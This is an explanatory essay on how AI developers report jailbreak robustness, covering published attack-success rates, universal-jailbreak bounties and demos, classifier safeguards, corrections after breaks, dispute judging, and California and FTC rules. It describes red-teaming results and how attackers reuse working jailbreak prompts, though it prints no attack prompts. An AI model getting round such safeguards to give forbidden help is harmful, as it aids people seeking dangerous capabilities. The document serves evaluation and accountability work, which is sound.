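xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports the share of attacks in which the model gave forbidden help, with production safeguards switched on. Between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, this share fell from 0.73% to 0.04% on a set of standard jailbreaks but rose from 1.5% to 3.9% on StrongREJECT, a public test. It was 1.0% for longer attacks. xAI deserves credit for publishing the worse result, but its jailbreak section omits the number of attempts. If every attempt counted equally, a rate of 0.04% implies at least 2,200 of them.

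xAI's 0.04% and the 8.5% of requests that Astra did not refuse do not show that Grok was 200 times as robust, because the companies used different prompts and OpenAI's system card tests leave out the production safeguards that xAI included. Results for the previous versions show how misleading a company's own figure can be. Grok 4.5 gave forbidden help in only 0.73% of xAI's standard attacks, yet FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that developing a universal jailbreak for it cost an average of $58. The same budget of random attacks found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol.

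Anthropic has sometimes stated how much testing was behind a robustness claim. In January 2026, it announced that no red-teamer had found a universal jailbreak in its new classifiers, and gave the number of hours and attempts behind that result. On 30 June, it wrote that "no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 have been discovered", and added that experts were still testing. That post defined "universal jailbreak" but didn't repeat the hours from the launch announcement.

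Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon dated 13 October 2026. Such cards should cover "known limitations, mitigation approaches, and safety performance", according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). In a safety report on the older Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind describes looking for cases where the model "could plausibly provide threat actors meaningful uplift" toward severe chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, and calls its estimates of that harm "highly uncertain". A robustness claim could take its attacker and harm from this description of the risk, but the description does not claim that the model resists attack.

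The table compares these statements. A dash means that the statement itself omits the part, though the developer may give it elsewhere.

| Statement | System | Attacker | Harm | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January 2026 | New classifiers, final version | Red-teamers | Universal jailbreak | 1,700 hours, 198,000 attempts | None found; one serious vulnerability |
| Anthropic, 30 June 2026 | Fable 5 | — | Universal jailbreak | — | None found |
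| OpenAI, 1 September 2026 | Astra | OpenAI's own jailbreak tests | Forbidden cybersecurity help | — | 91.5% refused |
| OpenAI, 3 September 2026 | Astra | Offline tests, internal and external testers | — | — | "Significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| xAI, August 2026 | Grok 4.6 with production safeguards | Published and in-house jailbreaks | Forbidden help | — | 0.04%, 3.9% and 1.0% succeeded |
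| Google, on Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | "Threat actors" | Severe harm from weapons | — | None; describes the risk |

Effort is missing from five of the six statements, and none specifies a finding that would refute it.

### Rewriting "blocks 95% of jailbreaks"

Anthropic wrote that its first Constitutional Classifiers "blocked 95% of attacks that might otherwise bypass Claude's built-in safety training". Someone in a hurry could shorten this to "blocks 95% of jailbreaks". The figure comes from the automated test in which the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic prompts from 86% to 4.4%:

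relative reduction = (86 − 4.4) ÷ 86 = 94.9%

About 8,600 prompts worked without the classifiers and 440 with them. A company could describe this result accurately in several ways:

| Description | Figure |
|---|---|
| Prompts that succeeded despite the classifiers | 4.4% |
| Prompts that failed with the classifiers on | 95.6% |
| Reduction in successes, relative to no classifiers | 94.9% |
| Reduction in successes, in percentage points | 81.6 |

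A relative reduction leaves out the original success rate. A defense that cut successes from 2% to 0.1% would also "block 95%", although the model resisted nearly all the attacks without it. The short version also wrongly suggests that any given attacker has a 5% chance of success. Attackers don't pick prompts at random, and someone who finds one of the 440 prompts that work can keep using it.

A complete version of the claim might read:

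> In automated tests reported in February 2025, Anthropic's updated Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 jailbreak prompts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers are meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Software wrote the prompts in advance, so the test does not measure resistance to people who adapt their attacks. In a public demo that ended on 10 February, four entrants got answers to all eight forbidden questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. If someone repeated the automated test on the same version with 10,000 new prompts made in the same way, a success rate above 5% would refute the 4.4% figure. (13 February 2025)

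The 5% threshold allows for chance differences between samples. If the true rate is 4.4%, there is less than a one-in-twenty chance that the rates measured on two independent samples of 10,000 prompts will differ by more than 0.6 percentage points. Prompts built from the same templates are not fully independent, so a careful developer might set the threshold a little higher.

Few people will read a paragraph this long, so the headline has to be accurate on its own. "Classifiers stop 95% of prewritten jailbreak prompts that otherwise work" is only a few words longer than the original. Readers can learn from it that nobody adapted the attacks to the classifiers and that the percentage covers only prompts that work without them.

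### Rewriting "no universal jailbreak found"

A null result is harder to word because it describes past tests but also implies a forecast. A developer who wants to make that forecast should state it separately.

The launch claim for Claude Fable 5 makes a good example. With the details from the system card, and a forecast added for illustration, it becomes:

> When Claude Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, testers had found no universal jailbreak (one method that unblocks most or all cyber tasks) of its cybersecurity safeguards. In a public bounty, people made about 100,000 attempts, or an estimated 1,000 hours, against an older model with similar safeguards, Claude Opus 4.8. They found two jailbreaks, each for a single simple task. In a private round, testers made 2,000 submissions against Fable 5 itself without success. After about two days, the UK AI Security Institute got through some steps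 of longer attacks, and it was still working on its method at launch. Anthropic expects the launch safeguards to withstand 100 hours of work by an expert team. This forecast is wrong if a team takes less time to find one method that works on at least 30 of 40 agreed test tasks.

The 100 hours and the 40 tasks are invented. Anthropic forecast that the classifiers would withstand "several days" of expert attack, but the forecast doesn't specify how many days or what counts as success. Setting fixed numbers settles both questions before anyone has an interest in the answer.

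Publishing the test tasks would let a developer train its classifiers on them, and some tasks are too dangerous to publish. The developer could instead give the list of tasks to an outside judge and publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the list. Anyone who later received the list could recalculate the code and confirm that nobody had changed the tasks.

A suitable headline would be "No universal jailbreak in about 1,000 hours of testing, mostly on an older model with similar safeguards". It is less impressive than the original, but readers won't assume that people spent 1,000 hours attacking Fable 5.

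### How firm and how detailed a claim should be

Many developers hedge their claims to keep users from relying on them too much. Anthropic, for example, writes that it is "probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust". Companies have good reason to fear that people will repeat a firm statement without its conditions, because news reports often drop them, as some did with the tests of Constitutional Classifiers.

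A warning that some jailbreaks will succeed is consistent with one success or a thousand. If a company only issues such warnings, nobody can show that it was wrong, and its safeguards could get worse without contradicting anything it wrote. The company can fairly say that the warning was never meant to replace test results if it publishes those results beside it. Caution makes most sense for predictions about untried attacks, while a measured success rate needs only a margin of error.

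Athalye, Carlini and their colleagues favor firm and narrow claims because testers can refute them. But a developer can choose a claim so narrow that it will almost certainly survive testing, as the makers of the Bitfi wallet did when they counted an attack as successful only if it stole coins.

Carlini and colleagues partly address this objection by asking for tests against a realistic attacker, and under broader threat models when a developer presents a defense as general. A developer can also list what its claim excludes. If Bitfi had written that its claim did not cover tampering before delivery, buyers could have judged for themselves whether to call the wallet "unhackable".

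Detailed disclosure could also help attackers. The risk is greatest for known failures, because attackers can learn where to start from even a general description of what worked. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a developer should not depend on secrecy, but a company whose safeguards are still imperfect may gain useful time by keeping a weakness secret until it has a fix.

Most parts of a complete claim don't carry this risk, because an attacker gains almost nothing from the version number, the hours of testing, the number of testers or the number of successful attacks. A company can delay publishing the details of known failures until it has a repair, rather than withhold them permanently. Anthropic named the two kinds of attack that had beaten its first classifiers when it announced the system designed to stop them. Until a repair exists, a company can publish the number and severity of the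 failures and give the details only to outside reviewers. The UK institute similarly suggests publishing an edited justification and sharing more with relevant third parties.

### Correcting a claim after a break

When someone breaks a system, the developer has to work out which of its claims about the system, if any, were wrong. The developer should tell users about an attack even if it falls outside the threat model and so refutes none of those claims. If an attack does refute a claim, repairing the system the same day doesn't make the claim true again.

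Anthropic's claim that its updated Constitutional Classifiers were about as robust as the prototype needed a correction after the public demo of February 2025. A clear one could have read:

> 13 February 2025: An outside team found a universal jailbreak in our public demo. We no longer claim that the updated system is as robust as the prototype. Our figures from the automated test have not changed.

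This note would have withdrawn one claim and kept another, so readers wouldn't have had to guess whether the 4.4% figure was also in doubt. In January 2026, Anthropic instead summarized the episode as a bug bounty "in which one universal jailbreak was found". That summary merges the invited bounty, where testers found no universal jailbreak, with the public demo, where participants did find one. It also omits that the two groups attacked different versions.

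Some companies already keep dated change logs. OpenAI revised the Astra system card six days after publishing it, adding that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, and attributed the error to a misconfigured evaluation. xAI revised the Grok 4.6 card after five days and listed four tests with corrected results, but gave no causes. Neither log entry includes the old figures, so readers can't tell from the entries how large the errors were. None of these corrections followed a jailbreak, but the same kind of log would work for corrections that do.

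A developer who repairs a defense also needs to make a new claim about it. A figure like the 99% that Anthropic reported for the Amazon researchers' technique belongs in a correction if the developer makes clear that it covers one known technique. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends attacking a modified defense again with full knowledge of the change. The developer can't count hours spent testing the old version toward the new version's total.

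Updates can affect a company's comparisons too. OpenAI notes that the scores it gives for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and so differ from the scores at launch. A claim that a new model is more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol therefore needs to state the date or version of both models.

### Who should judge disputes

Developers usually decide whether an attack counts. They have the logs, the forbidden questions and the scoring rules, so they can often settle the facts quickly, but they also have the most to lose if the attack counts. When Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, outsiders couldn't examine all the evidence behind Anthropic's denial. The attacker has the opposite interest, because their fame depends on succeeding.

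Anthropic and its partners are drafting their severity scale, and OpenAI is working with industry partners on a common jailbreak rating system. Shared definitions would prevent some disputes, because both sides would know before the attack what "universal" or "critical" meant. But a company that helps write the definitions shouldn't also make the final decision on how they apply to its own model.

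Government testers can work with dangerous material and depend less on a company's goodwill. But CAISI, the US government's testing center, would still have had a conflict of interest in judging the Fable 5 dispute, because it belongs to the department that had imposed the export controls. An independent group such as FAR.AI avoids that conflict, but it depends on funding and access, and its automated judge missed nearly a quarter of successful jailbreaks.

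Ideally, the developer would fix the test tasks and the definition of success in advance, and an outside body that neither the developer nor the attacker controls would try to reproduce the attack on the version named in the claim. The developer would have to hand over the relevant logs, and the outside body would publish its decision and reasons but not the prompt that worked. The unresolved argument over sound quality in SDMI's contest shows why the rules have to be set in advance.

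### Legal limits in December 2026

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced AI models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or how the developers manage it. The law defines catastrophic risk roughly as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. This rule could easily cover a claim about biology safeguards, but it probably wouldn't cover a claim that a chatbot won't leak a customer's address.

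The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances. A company that honestly reports that testers found no jailbreak should therefore be safe even if someone finds one the next day. It would be in a weaker position if it repeated the claim after learning of the jailbreak, or implied that people had tested one model when most of them had attacked another.

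SB 53 also covers false or misleading statements by large developers about whether they follow their own safety frameworks, the documents that explain how they will manage severe risks. A promise in a framework to test safeguards before every release can therefore have legal consequences in California. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counts twelve companies that published frameworks after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and notes that new laws increasingly include these frameworks in their reporting requirements.

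When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. It may remove details to protect public safety, cybersecurity or trade secrets. If it does, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. These rules weaken the argument that a developer must choose between helping attackers and publishing nothing.

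The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, applies an older rule to all advertising. A company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, and if it cites a particular level of testing, it must have done that testing. In December 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision, a maker of facial-recognition software, of lacking adequate evidence for what was in effect a robustness claim, that its system could not be fooled by a photo or video. In April 2025 the agency alleged that Workado had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, although independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content. Workado had built the detector to classify academic writing, so its claim was much broader than its evidence. Both companies settled and agreed to back up such claims with reliable evidence.

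These rules give developers a reason to be vague. Courts usually treat vague praise as opinion, so "strong safeguards" is legally safer than "4.4% of attacks succeeded", although the number is far more useful. A developer can reduce the legal risk of a precise claim by stating its limits and keeping supporting records, both of which a good claim requires anyway.

Outside auditors may soon check some of those records. Reuters (December 2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline puts into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from 29 September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor could confirm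 that a company follows its testing procedures without comparing its launch announcement with the test results, so the accord will improve public claims only if the auditors' work includes that comparison.
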